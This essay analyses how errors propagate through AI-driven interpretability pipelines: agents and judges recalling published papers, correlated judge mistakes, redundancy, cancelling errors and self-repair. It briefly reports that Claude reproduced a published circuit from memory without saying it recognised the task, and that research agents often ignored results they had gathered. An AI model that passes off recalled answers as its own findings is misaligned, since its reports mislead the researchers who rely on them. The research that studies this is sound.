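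When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the components by number and described their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. The agent, the judge and the answer key can therefore all depend on the same published paper. If the paper is wrong, an agent that remembers it gets credit for repeating the mistake.

This could easily happen. For the same task in another model, Pythia-160M, experts had described one component as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the component attended most to the previous word in only 42% of them. An agent that recalled the published description would have scored better than one that reported its own results.

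Recall of a published paper can be hard to spot. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms, and it didn't reproduce the paper perfectly. Still, on a task about tracking which objects are in which boxes, it could guess something close to the published mechanism without running an experiment.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed shuffled results into its experimental results. Its performance hardly changed until the shuffled results had a weight of more than 0.7, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the experiments mattered, since the noise would have made little difference if Claude had been working from memory alone. Performance may have held up at lower weights because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern through the noise.

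The same question arises for the Dallas prompt, since *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* made it well known. GPT-5 mini also sees the prompt when it forms the groups, so it could produce a Texas group from the prompt alone. Patel and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing it to base group names on the feature descriptions and not on the prompt. Shuffling the descriptions between features, as the *Pitfalls* researchers shuffled their results, would show whether the instructions work. If GPT-5 mini still produced a tidy Texas group, the group would have come from the prompt.

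The *Pitfalls* study also proposes a check for groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words, that uses no language model and no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers measured this change for every pair of heads in a circuit and calculated whether heads were closer, by this measure, to others in their own group than to those in other groups. The score runs from −1 to 1. Across the five tasks tested, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and expert groups between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but usually worse than the experts'.

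On four of the five tasks, groups that scored higher tended to match the experts' groups more closely, so the score seems to measure something real. However, it can't detect a wrong description of a correct group, and researchers would need to adapt it somewhat before using it on dictionary features.

### Agreement between judges

If shared errors between language models were very damaging, we might expect a pipeline's scores to change a lot when a different model does the grading. Patel and colleagues tested this on 15 hand-annotated graphs, using judges from three companies: GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Text detection applies the five-out-of-ten test to a whole group. Random guessing scores 10% on feature detection and 50% on text detection.

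| Test | Groups | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature detection | Random | 22.1% | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Feature detection | Made by people | 66.6% | 65.7% | 58.3% |
| Feature detection | Made by the pipeline | 93.4% | 93.3% | 84.9% |
| Text detection | Random | 54.7% | 54.2% | 50.3% |
| Text detection | Made by people | 81.8% | 81.9% | 72.0% |
| Text detection | Made by the pipeline | 83.2% | 81.3% | 70.9% |

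The results hardly change between the first two judges. Claude Haiku gives lower scores, but the broad order of the methods stays the same. Patel and colleagues conclude that the judge's bias is not a significant confounder. The test is good evidence against one worry, that the pipeline does well on feature detection because GPT-5 mini gives higher scores to text in its own style.

The text detection scores are a little less reassuring. The pipeline beats people by 1.4 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge, but loses to them by 0.6 points with Gemini and 1.1 with Claude Haiku. With only 15 graphs, differences this small could easily be noise, but they are in the direction we would expect from Goel and colleagues' results, since the pipeline does best when judged by the model that built it.

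More importantly, the experiment changed only the judge, and GPT-5 mini wrote the feature descriptions in every case. On feature detection, all three judges therefore read the same descriptions, including any wrong ones, and all would match "towns in Texas" to the Texas group. On text detection, the judges see the texts, but Claude and Gemini could still make the same mistakes as GPT-5 mini, such as placing Hobbs in Texas.

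Philosophers of science have studied when agreement counts as evidence. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) discusses the long tradition of using several methods to establish a single result. It opens with a passage from Charles Peirce, who wanted philosophical reasoning to resemble a cable rather than a chain, because a cable can be strong even if each fibre is weak. Wimsatt calls a result robust if several methods that are at least partly independent all find it. If the methods agree because of something they share, the robustness is false.

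Using models from different companies isn't enough for genuine robustness. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish evidence that depends on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent, and argue that the first doesn't guarantee the second. Verdicts from three judges with different weights and developers are a clear example of the first.

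An example shows how much the distinction can matter. Suppose 80% of labels are right, and each judge approves 90% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. If one judge approves a label, the chance that it is right rises to 94.7%. If three judges approve it, and their decisions are independent among right labels and among wrong ones, the chance is 99.7%.

Now suppose that 15% of the wrong labels contain a misreading that all three judges share, so all three approve them. Each judge independently approves about 6% of the other wrong labels, so each still approves 20% of wrong labels overall. Someone who tested the judges one at a time would see no change. But a label that all three approve now has a 95.1% chance of being right, so the second and third judges add almost nothing.

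We can't tell from the table which of these situations Patel and colleagues' pipeline is in, because all three judges would give similar scores in both. They list their use of a single annotator as a limitation. Replacing GPT-5 mini as the explainer would be more informative than changing the judge again, since it would show how many labels depend on how GPT-5 mini interprets the texts. But several explainers could make the same mistake about New Mexico. Turning the feature up in Gemma itself would avoid this problem, because the result wouldn't depend on where the judges place Hobbs. On a suitable prompt about a state capital, a feature for towns in New Mexico should push the answer towards Santa Fe and not Austin.

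## When do errors cancel or get repaired?

A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. The pipeline may have more evidence for a claim than it needs, so the correct part is enough (redundancy), or two mistakes may push the result in opposite directions and offset each other (cancellation).

Suppose Gemma uses three Texas features on the Dallas prompt and the explainer labels two of them correctly. The grouping step can still form a Texas group, and correcting the third label would change little. Suppose instead that an attribution graph overestimates one influence on "Austin" by 0.3 and underestimates another by 0.3. The total is right, but correcting only one of the two errors would make it wrong by 0.3. Improving a step is therefore harmless when a conclusion is right because of redundancy, but it can make a conclusion wrong when that conclusion depends on errors cancelling.

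### How much of the evidence has to be right

Engineers call a system that works whenever at least k of its n parts work a k-out-of-n system. If each part works with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that j particular parts work and the rest fail is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n − j)!) ways to choose those j parts. Adding up the cases from k to n gives

P(at least k of n work) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = k, k + 1, …, n

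Lusser's law is the case k = n. Carhart's missile with a standby guidance system is the case k = 1 and n = 2.

Suppose a concept has three features, and the explainer describes each one correctly 80% of the time. All three descriptions are right 51% of the time (0.8³), at least two are right 90% of the time, and at least one is right 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). Extra features make the strict requirement harder to meet and the lenient one easier:

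| Features for the concept | All descriptions right | Most right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 90% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 11% | 97% | over 99.99% |

These figures assume independent errors. If a tenth of the errors came from a fault in the shared dictionary that makes all three descriptions wrong, the 99.2% would fall to about 97%.

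The right value of k depends on what the next step does with wrong labels. Patel and colleagues tell GPT-5 mini to leave weak or isolated features ungrouped, so a Texas feature with a meaningless label is probably left out. One correct label may then be enough to form a Texas group. But if the explainer mislabels two of the three features as "Oklahoma", GPT-5 mini may form an Oklahoma group as well, and a reader needs a majority of correct labels to know which state matters. Even one misplaced feature can falsify the claim that suppressing the group removes only Texas.

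Most claims need several concepts, each with its own group of redundant features. Suppose the Dallas claim needs groups for Dallas, Texas, "capital" and "Austin", with three features in each group, and each description is independently right 80% of the time. All twelve descriptions are right only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). But if one correct description per group is enough, all four groups are usable about 97% of the time (0.992⁴). Counting wrong descriptions would make the labelling step look very unreliable, although its errors rarely damage the conclusion.

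### What the 97 out of 100 shows

Two results from Patel and colleagues look like an example of this. To test single descriptions, they showed a language model the texts that activate a feature and the words it promotes, along with ten descriptions, nine of which belonged to other features. The model picked the right description 79.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet the full pipeline found the middle concept on 97 of the 100 prompts about capitals.

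Reading the three failures showed that in one, the graph had no suitable feature, so better labelling could not have helped. In the other two, the graph contained a feature for the middle concept, but the pipeline hadn't put it in a group.

They also tested whether the groups affect Gemma's answers. Setting a middle-concept group's activity to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the activity raised that probability. Both effects held whether Gemma had originally answered the prompt correctly or incorrectly.

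If each description is right 80% of the time, having several per concept does not necessarily make a conclusion based on them right 97% of the time.

The two figures come from different prompts. The 79.9% is for 15 graphs on mixed subjects, including currencies, seasons, grammar and small sums. Those graphs had about 585 features each, compared with an average of about 45 for the graphs on capitals. Accuracy also varies between tasks, and was 73% on 20 graphs for addition problems. Features for states and countries may be unusually easy to describe. If the explainer gets them right 97% of the time, a single feature per prompt is enough to explain the result without redundancy.

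The 79.9% also isn't the probability that a description is correct. If the model recognised the right description in some cases and guessed in the rest, it recognised about 78% (0.799 = 0.777 + 0.223 × 0.1). But some failures may involve good descriptions. If a graph has three Texas features with nearly the same description, the model could easily pick the wrong one, so redundancy would lower the score.

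A more serious problem is that GPT-5 mini could infer "Texas" from the prompt without using the features. It also sees Gemma's likely next words, which make this easier because "Austin" identifies the state. GPT-5 mini is told to take group names from the descriptions, which should discourage such guessing, but it is also told to consider whether a group is an intermediate step in the reasoning when deciding what to keep. Patel and colleagues then counted a success when a group name contained the middle concept, and corrected false matches by hand. A group called "Texas" that contained the wrong features would therefore have counted as a success.

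There is some evidence that GPT-5 mini relies on the descriptions. Patel and colleagues ran the same pipeline on graphs made of Gemma's individual neurons instead of dictionary features. For the Burlington prompt, whose answer is Montpelier, the pipeline found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. GPT-5 mini had the same instructions and prompt in both cases, so if it were simply inferring the state, it should have produced a Vermont group both times. This is only one prompt, but the comparison is fairly direct.

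The addition problems also suggest that GPT-5 mini did not often fill in mechanisms from general knowledge. Its general knowledge certainly includes carrying digits, but in about 200 addition graphs, only 12 of its 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to a digit or some other piece of the text.

These graphs also show where redundancy stops working. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds with two parallel pathways, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. The groups for Gemma scored well on the automated tests but were too coarse to reveal anything of this kind. Even a hundred correct "digit 4" labels don't explain how the model adds. The k-out-of-n formula applies only if at least some of the evidence contains the information required for the conclusion.

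The suppression test is stronger evidence, because GPT-5 mini's knowledge of geography can't change Gemma's answer. But the graphs contain only the features with the most influence on the output, so suppressing almost any group of them might lower the probability of the right answer. Suppressing an equally influential group unrelated to the state would be a useful comparison. Swapping in another state's features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with California, would be better.

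To test redundancy directly, researchers could hide the prompt and Gemma's predictions from GPT-5 mini and have experts check every label in the 100 graphs. If errors are independent, each label is right 80% of the time, and one correct label is enough, the pipeline should find the middle concept on about 80% of prompts with one relevant feature, 96% with two and 99.2% with three. It should almost never find the concept when all the relevant labels are wrong. If it does find the concept in those cases when the prompt is visible, the name must have come from the prompt.

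In the final pass of Patel and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 mini reviews its own groups to repair earlier mistakes. On the 15 graphs, this review reduced the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3 and raised the feature detection score from 92.3% to 93.4%. But when the researchers gave the pipeline only the 50, 100, 150 or 200 most influential features, the review raised the score in two cases and lowered it in the other two, by at most 1.3 points, which looks like noise. The reviewer is the same model reading the same descriptions, so it can move a feature that doesn't fit its group but can't detect a wrong label. The test with three different judges had the same limitation.

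### Backups inside the model

Redundancy in language models makes them harder to analyse. Researchers often test a component by ablating it (removing its contribution) and measuring how much the behaviour changes. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that during factual recall, ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate by increasing its effect, which is known as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual attention heads and to the full range of text that models train on. The repair is imperfect and noisy, and it varies from head to head.

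The best-known case is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Three attention heads, the name movers, help write "Mary" as the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 2.57 between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Removing all three name movers changed this gap by only 0.28. Eight other heads take over when the name movers are gone, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the name movers account for only about a tenth of the behaviour. Removing the name movers and these backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each one separately did in total.

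Testing components one at a time can fail. In a simplified model, component A writes the answer, B writes it only when A is missing, and C does nothing. Removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so all three seem irrelevant. Once A is gone, removing B destroys the answer, while removing C still has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup like B can be impossible to tell apart from C using any score based only on a component's activation, its gradient (how sensitive the output is to it) and the effect of removing it alone.

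Attribution graphs can miss backup components because the software builds them from a run in which every component is working. A dormant backup would have little or no influence in that run, so pruning would probably remove it. The graph could correctly describe how the model reaches the answer and still lead to a wrong prediction about what happens when someone suppresses a component.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67.

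The method requires the researcher to identify the primary heads first. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with 16 wrong sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did a similar amount of damage. The AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Misidentifying the primary heads therefore also hides their backups.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most compensating components are counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time, rather than backups that switch on when it is removed. Removing the main component takes away the signal they respond to, so their opposing effect weakens, which looks like help.

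Removing a component completely can't distinguish these accounts, since it shows only one state besides the normal one. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the main component's signal by degrees. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at λ = 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would take for a statement of the opposite kind. At each dose, they measured how much another component r supports the correct verdict:

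E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

Here own_r is what the component contributes regardless of the main neurons, and γ_r is how strongly it follows them. A component with a negative γ_r is a counterweight. The measurements lay close to a straight line, whereas they would have stayed flat and then risen if components switched on when the signal disappeared. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 toward the correct verdict in the normal model, and its contribution rose to +3.9 as Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the main signal. They fitted each line to three doses and tested it on two others, where it explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

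If a backup is dormant, researchers can find it only by removing other components. If it is a counterweight, it is visible in the normal model, but an analyst would see it opposing the answer and might never guess that it limits the damage when something else fails. GPT-2's backups are probably not perfectly dormant, because methods that used only the intact model did a little better than chance at finding them. In the same circuit, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads. Seven followed the straight line, all of them as counterweights, and the other three may work in some other way. The ratio of counterweights to other components also depends on how they chose the 81, since they looked for components that write words related to truth or falsity.

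Whichever account is right, ablation tends to underestimate a component's importance when other components compensate for its loss. When Patel and colleagues suppressed the middle-concept groups, Gemma's probability of the right answer fell, but the drop may understate how much Gemma relies on those groups. For the same reason, a researcher who suppresses the Texas features and still gets "Austin" shouldn't conclude that the model never uses Texas. Another route may have made up for the loss, even one that contributes little or nothing on an ordinary run.

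### When errors have opposite signs

A counterweight offsets another component inside the model. Errors in an analysis can offset each other in the same way when a later step adds them up. For example, the edges into a feature in an attribution graph add up, so their errors do too. For n errors e₁ to eₙ,

Var(e₁ + … + eₙ) = Var(e₁) + … + Var(eₙ) + 2 × (sum of Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs)

Variance measures how widely an error spreads around its average. The covariance of two errors is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Independent errors have a covariance of zero, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.

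If two errors each have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 when they are independent, 0.45 when their correlation is −0.9, and 1.95 when it is +0.9. The combined error is therefore typically more than four times as large with the positive correlation as with the negative one.

With many errors, even weak correlations make a large difference. If n errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is

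nσ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The sum of ten independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance 10σ². If every pair has a correlation of −1/9, the errors cancel completely and the variance is zero. With a correlation of +1/9, the variance is 20σ², twice that of the independent case. A researcher checking one pair at a time could easily overlook a correlation this small.

The formula covers only the spread of the errors. Their averages add up separately, so if ten edges are each too high by 0.1 on average, the total is too high by 1.0 on average, whatever the correlations.

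Right-or-wrong steps can cancel too if a mistake reverses the direction of an effect. Suppose the true path runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, with each promoting the next, but the analysis reports that Dallas suppresses Texas and Texas suppresses Austin. The net effect comes out right, since suppressing something that suppresses "Austin" promotes it. In a path of n steps, where each independently has a probability e of being reversed, the net direction is right whenever the number of reversals is even:

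P(net direction right) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

With ten steps and a 5% chance of reversal at each, the probability of getting the right net direction is 67%, while the probability of having no reversals is 60%. The difference comes from reversals that cancel, so in roughly one in nine of the analyses with the right net direction, the stated mechanism is wrong. As the path gets longer, the probability of getting the right net direction falls towards 50%.

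### A better step and a worse prediction

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, greatly reduced the error in one step of an analysis and found that the final prediction became less accurate. The experiments use TopK dictionaries, which score every feature, keep the k highest positive scores as coefficients and set the rest to zero. In the main pair of dictionaries, for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, k is 16 out of 32,768 features.

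Suppose a researcher zeroes one feature at layer 3 and wants to know how the coefficients at layer 4 will change. A standard attribution graph estimates this from derivatives, the rates at which the layer-4 scores respond to small changes at layer 3. It assumes that the same 16 features stay selected, but zeroing a single feature changed the selection in 84% of cases. When the selection changes, a feature just below the cutoff jumps from zero to a sizeable coefficient, while another drops to zero.

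Li proposes a margin graph, which applies the same estimated changes to all 32,768 scores and then picks the top 16 again. The error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. The median error fell from 0.739 for the standard graph to 0.121 for the margin graph.

The next test was whether the better coefficients also give a better prediction of the model's output. Li used subject–verb agreement, as Marks and colleagues had, with prompts such as "The doctor near the cabinets". For each intervention, Li wrote the predicted coefficients into the model at layer 4 and compared the effect on the model's preference for the correct verb with the effect of the real intervention. The results for the 4,893 interventions whose true effect was large enough to count were:

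| Coefficients written into layer 4 | Mean error in the predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (predicting no effect) | 0.237 |
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random extra features | 0.185 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no effect. It failed the success criteria Li had set before running the test.

The cause is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and scores of 1.01 and 1.00, and only one can be active. A small intervention lowers the first score to 0.99, so the second feature replaces it. The reconstruction loses 1.01 units in one direction and gains 1.00 in the other, a change of about 1.4, although the activation may have moved by only a few hundredths. The reconstruction error must therefore change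 by almost the same amount in the opposite direction.

In Li's measurements on five pairs of TopK dictionaries, the features that entered or left the selection changed the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation changed. Inside the model, a shift in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test held the reconstruction error at its pre-intervention value, so the excess remained.

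The test with the standard graph left out two large changes, one in the selection of features and one in the reconstruction error. They nearly offset each other, so leaving out both did little harm, which is the kind of cancellation that matters for a pipeline. When the margin graph restored one of them, the prediction got worse. The exact coefficients confirm this, because they contain no selection error and still gave a mean error of 0.269. When Li also updated the reconstruction error, they reproduced the true effect almost perfectly, as they must, since the two parts then add up to the real activation.

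But the two errors had to offset each other, because the reconstruction error is defined as whatever the reconstruction leaves out. An artificial jump in one always appears in reverse in the other. One could also argue that the standard graph made no real mistake about the output, since the activation never made the jump. Whether there is an error to cancel depends on the claim. If the claim is that suppressing a feature makes the model less likely to choose the singular verb, the two omissions offset each other. If the claim is that suppressing one feature turns on another, nothing offsets the mistake, and the standard graph will often be wrong.

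The cancellation also doesn't carry over to further steps. Li passed the predicted changes through a second block of the model and measured the error in the coefficients at the third layer. The error was 0.884 starting from the standard graph's coefficients and 0.999 starting from the margin graph's. A calculation that skipped the middle dictionary and followed the raw activations through both blocks had an error of 0.053.

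Li's result covers one task and one pair of dictionaries in a very small model, Pythia-70M. Li planned a second task, copying repeated sequences, but the model wasn't good enough at it. Li also says that the errors from the two sources can't simply be added or subtracted, because the rest of the model isn't linear. Still, the result suggests that if a pipeline's final score falls after one step is improved, the improved step may be fine and the fault may lie in another step that the old version happened to compensate for. In Li's case, going back to the standard graph would restore the better output score, but updating the reconstruction error would remove the actual mistake.

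### Why cancellation may fail on other prompts

The covariance in the formula for the sum of errors is an average over a particular set of prompts. On a different set, it can be closer to zero, or positive, even if each error keeps the same typical size.

As an invented example, suppose a graph misses the direct link from a city to its state's capital, which makes its estimate of the total influence too low by 0.3, but also overestimates the route through the state by 0.3. On prompts about Dallas and other famous cities, the errors cancel and the total is right. But the model may have memorised the direct link only for famous cities. In that case, a prompt about a small town has no direct link to miss, so the total is too high by 0.3. Validating the graph on famous cities would not reveal this error.

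Sometimes errors cancel only on average, not on individual prompts. If the total is too high by 0.3 on half the prompts and too low by 0.3 on the other half, the average error is zero, but the analysis is wrong on every prompt. If it is too high by 0.3 on 80% of prompts and too low by 0.3 on the other 20%, the average error is 0.18. Li avoids this problem by averaging the absolute size of the errors, so errors on different interventions can't cancel.

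Li's data suggest that the cancellation depends on the intervention and on the type of dictionary. Even within a single task, the margin graph gave the better prediction on 22% of the interventions. Li also studied a ReLU dictionary, which keeps every feature with a positive score, so a feature enters at a coefficient near zero instead of jumping to the cutoff as it does in a TopK dictionary. There, the features that entered or left the selection produced a change only 0.045 times as large as the activation's own change, which left little for the reconstruction error to offset. A researcher who switched from a TopK dictionary to a ReLU dictionary therefore couldn't assume that the same errors would cancel.

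Redundancy is usually less fragile than cancellation. If descriptions that were right 80% of the time are right only 70% of the time on new prompts, the chance that at least one of three independent descriptions is right falls from 99.2% to 97.3%. By comparison, if the correlation between two equally large errors changes from −0.9 to zero, the typical size of their sum roughly triples. But redundancy can also fail on new prompts. A concept with three features on one prompt may have only one on another, and the descriptions may share a misreading that didn't matter on the original prompts.

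It is less clear whether self-repair works the same way across contexts. *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether the same heads compensate in each one. Gong and colleagues tested their method on 12 further cases from four kinds of mechanism. In 11 of them, the heads whose effect grew most after the removal tended to be the ones doing the repair. This suggests that their method works beyond the Mary and John sentence, but not that the same backup works for every task.

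A team that wants to rely on two errors cancelling would have to check that they still cancel on the new prompts. One way is to correct each error separately on those prompts, as Li did with the exact coefficients, and see whether the result gets worse each time but better when both are corrected. If correcting one error alone now improves the result, the two no longer cancel.

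## When does one error make the next more likely?

A wrong result at one step can cause errors at later steps, although two errors can also cancel and leave the conclusion right. For example, if the explainer labels the New Mexico feature "towns in Texas", the grouping step puts it in the Texas group, and a reviewer who reads the group's name first may look only for evidence that the feature represents Texas.

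None of this lowers chain reliability. The chain rule multiplies only clean-input reliabilities, so what happens after a mistake doesn't affect the product. With ten steps at 95% clean-input reliability each, about 40% of analyses contain at least one error, whether the first error leads to nine more or to none. But later steps that build on a mistake don't repair or reveal it, which lowers conclusion reliability.

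### How much recovery matters

Suppose an analysis is either right or wrong after each step. A step keeps a right analysis right with probability 0.95 and brings a wrong one back to the right track with probability s, as in Miranda's model of a long answer. If pₖ is the probability that the analysis is right after step k, then

pₖ₊₁ = 0.95pₖ + s(1 − pₖ)

Starting from a correct analysis, the solution after n steps is

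pₙ = p* + (1 − p*)(0.95 − s)ⁿ, where p* = s/(s + 0.05)

| s | A wrong analysis is still wrong after one more step | Right after 10 steps | Right after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 86% | 86% |

Chain reliability is 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty in every row. A right analysis has a 5% chance of being wrong after the next step. When s is 0.3, an analysis that is already wrong has a 70% chance, which is 14 times higher. The two chances would be equal only if s were 0.95. Reinforcement moves s towards 0, where conclusion reliability equals chain reliability. Conclusion reliability can't fall below chain reliability as long as an analysis with no errors always reaches a true conclusion.

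In the model, s does not depend on how long ago the error occurred. In practice, old errors may be harder to undo because more of the analysis depends on them. If s is 0.3 immediately after an error and halves with each further step, the ten-step analysis ends up right 75% of the time instead of 86%.

Reinforcement also makes errors harder to detect. Suppose 60 of 100 analyses are right and a reviewer rejects half of the 40 wrong ones but none of the right ones. Of the 80 that remain, 75% are right. If the reviewer reads the pipeline's conclusion first and rejects only a tenth of the wrong ones, 96 remain and 62.5% of those are right.

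### An expert who read the consensus first

Kim and colleagues saw something like this among their three experts. Two looked for a pattern in a feature's passages before reading the phrases on which the explainers agreed, while the third read those phrases first. For one feature, the explainers agreed on "missing". The third expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and marked the descriptions as inadequate. In the next stage, the expert noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to well explained. The expert reversed two more labels in the same way. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and report that the other two experts did not show it.

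This is weak evidence about how common anchoring is, because it covers only three labels by one person, and the reading order wasn't randomized. The three cases are also the ones that were repaired. Features with inadequate descriptions went to a further stage, where the expert could look at them again, but features marked as well explained got no further review. If reading the consensus first had led the expert to accept a bad description, no later stage would have exposed the mistake, so s was zero for errors of that kind.

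The same expert checked descriptions against their automatic scores but kept the original judgment every time, even when a score below chance prompted a second look. Two of the experts each labelled only two features by hand as cases where the explainers had missed the context, and their classifiers then extended this category to 731 and 590 features. An error in one of the two hand labels could therefore affect hundreds of other labels.

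### Wrong results given to language models

Several experiments measure recovery directly by giving a language model a wrong intermediate result. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested agents that use simulated tools, such as a weather service and a calendar. After an agent chose its first call, Gurram's software replaced one value in the call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. In that example, the agent then received the weather for Manchester and carried on.

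Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong answers rose from 52% to 75%. The effect was larger when the altered call ran without technical errors. In those cases, agents solved 277 tasks correctly without the change but got 186 of them (67%) wrong with it. Most often, the agent never repeated the call with the right value.

The agents therefore recovered about a third of the time over a whole run, which is much worse than s = 0.3 at every step. If nine steps remain after an error, an agent with s = 0.3 would repair it 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹). Repairing a third of errors over nine steps corresponds to an s of about 0.044, and the ten-step analysis would then end up right 67% of the time. Gurram's models are old, however, and include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

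Recovery also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that when a failure occurred along the way, models with extended reasoning were still right in 23% of runs on a set of visual puzzles and 46% on a set of mathematical problems with images. On a logic benchmark, models without extended reasoning were right in 24.5% of runs with a failure and 96 to 99% of runs without one.

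The best evidence for a high s comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They tested nine open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by altering that thinking partway through. Some alterations added a faulty step or a made-up mathematical fact. Each model then continued from the altered text eight times. In most cases, the models solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight attempts.

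*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much less recovery. The researchers began a model's reasoning with a summary of its own correct solution, either leaving the result unchanged or changing it by 1 or 10. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 94.8% of questions correctly when the summary's result was right and 28.5% when it was wrong. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

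Von Recum and colleagues tested the same small DeepSeek model, so a difference between models can't fully explain the gap. The type of error probably matters more. They inserted one bad step into otherwise correct reasoning, on problems that all nine models could solve. Liao and colleagues supplied what looked like a finished solution and used competition questions that the model got right only some of the time. A wrong label in an interpretability pipeline is more like the error in Liao and colleagues' test, since the next step receives the label without the reasoning behind it.

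The experiments also disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage. A constant s implies that late errors are worse, because they leave fewer chances for repair. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics. A wrong number reduced accuracy by 14.6% at the second of four steps and by 51.7% at the last. But in experiments by von Recum and colleagues, early changes did more harm than late ones, as we would expect if an early error affects every later step. Both effects could occur in a pipeline, and it isn't clear which would be stronger.

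### Why later steps don't correct the error

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about invented people and events, which the models answered by searching a small collection of documents. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. This lowered accuracy by 42 to 44 percentage points for the two GPT-5.6 models and by 15 to 34 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-Next, but did not detectably lower it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Reinforcement is therefore not inevitable, and s can differ greatly between models.

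The wrong suggestion made searches by the GPT-5.6 models return evidence against it less often, by 41 and 56 points. Searches by Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax returned opposing evidence as often as before, but their accuracy still fell. Instructions to look for counter-evidence are unlikely to fix both problems, because Xiao and Yu found that a model given such instructions could open more of the opposing documents and still become less accurate.

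A related experiment changed only the order of the search results. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models gave that answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the order made no detectable difference to nine of them. The two conditions differ in more than one way, but the comparison suggests that models resist a bad starting point better when they have the original evidence available.

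Many pipelines don't provide that evidence. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, the steps that form and refine the groups don't receive the texts behind the feature descriptions. If the description is "towns in Texas", nothing in their input mentions Hobbs or Clovis, so even a perfect grouping model would have little chance of detecting the mistake. The way the pipeline passes on information therefore keeps s close to zero for errors in the descriptions. Giving the grouping step a few of the activating texts for each feature would make recovery possible.

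Access to evidence isn't enough if the model ignores it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of research agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it, and in 71% it never revised a belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the runs, so these figures depend on one model's judgement. The 71% is also hard to interpret as a failure rate, because an agent whose first idea was right has less need to revise it.

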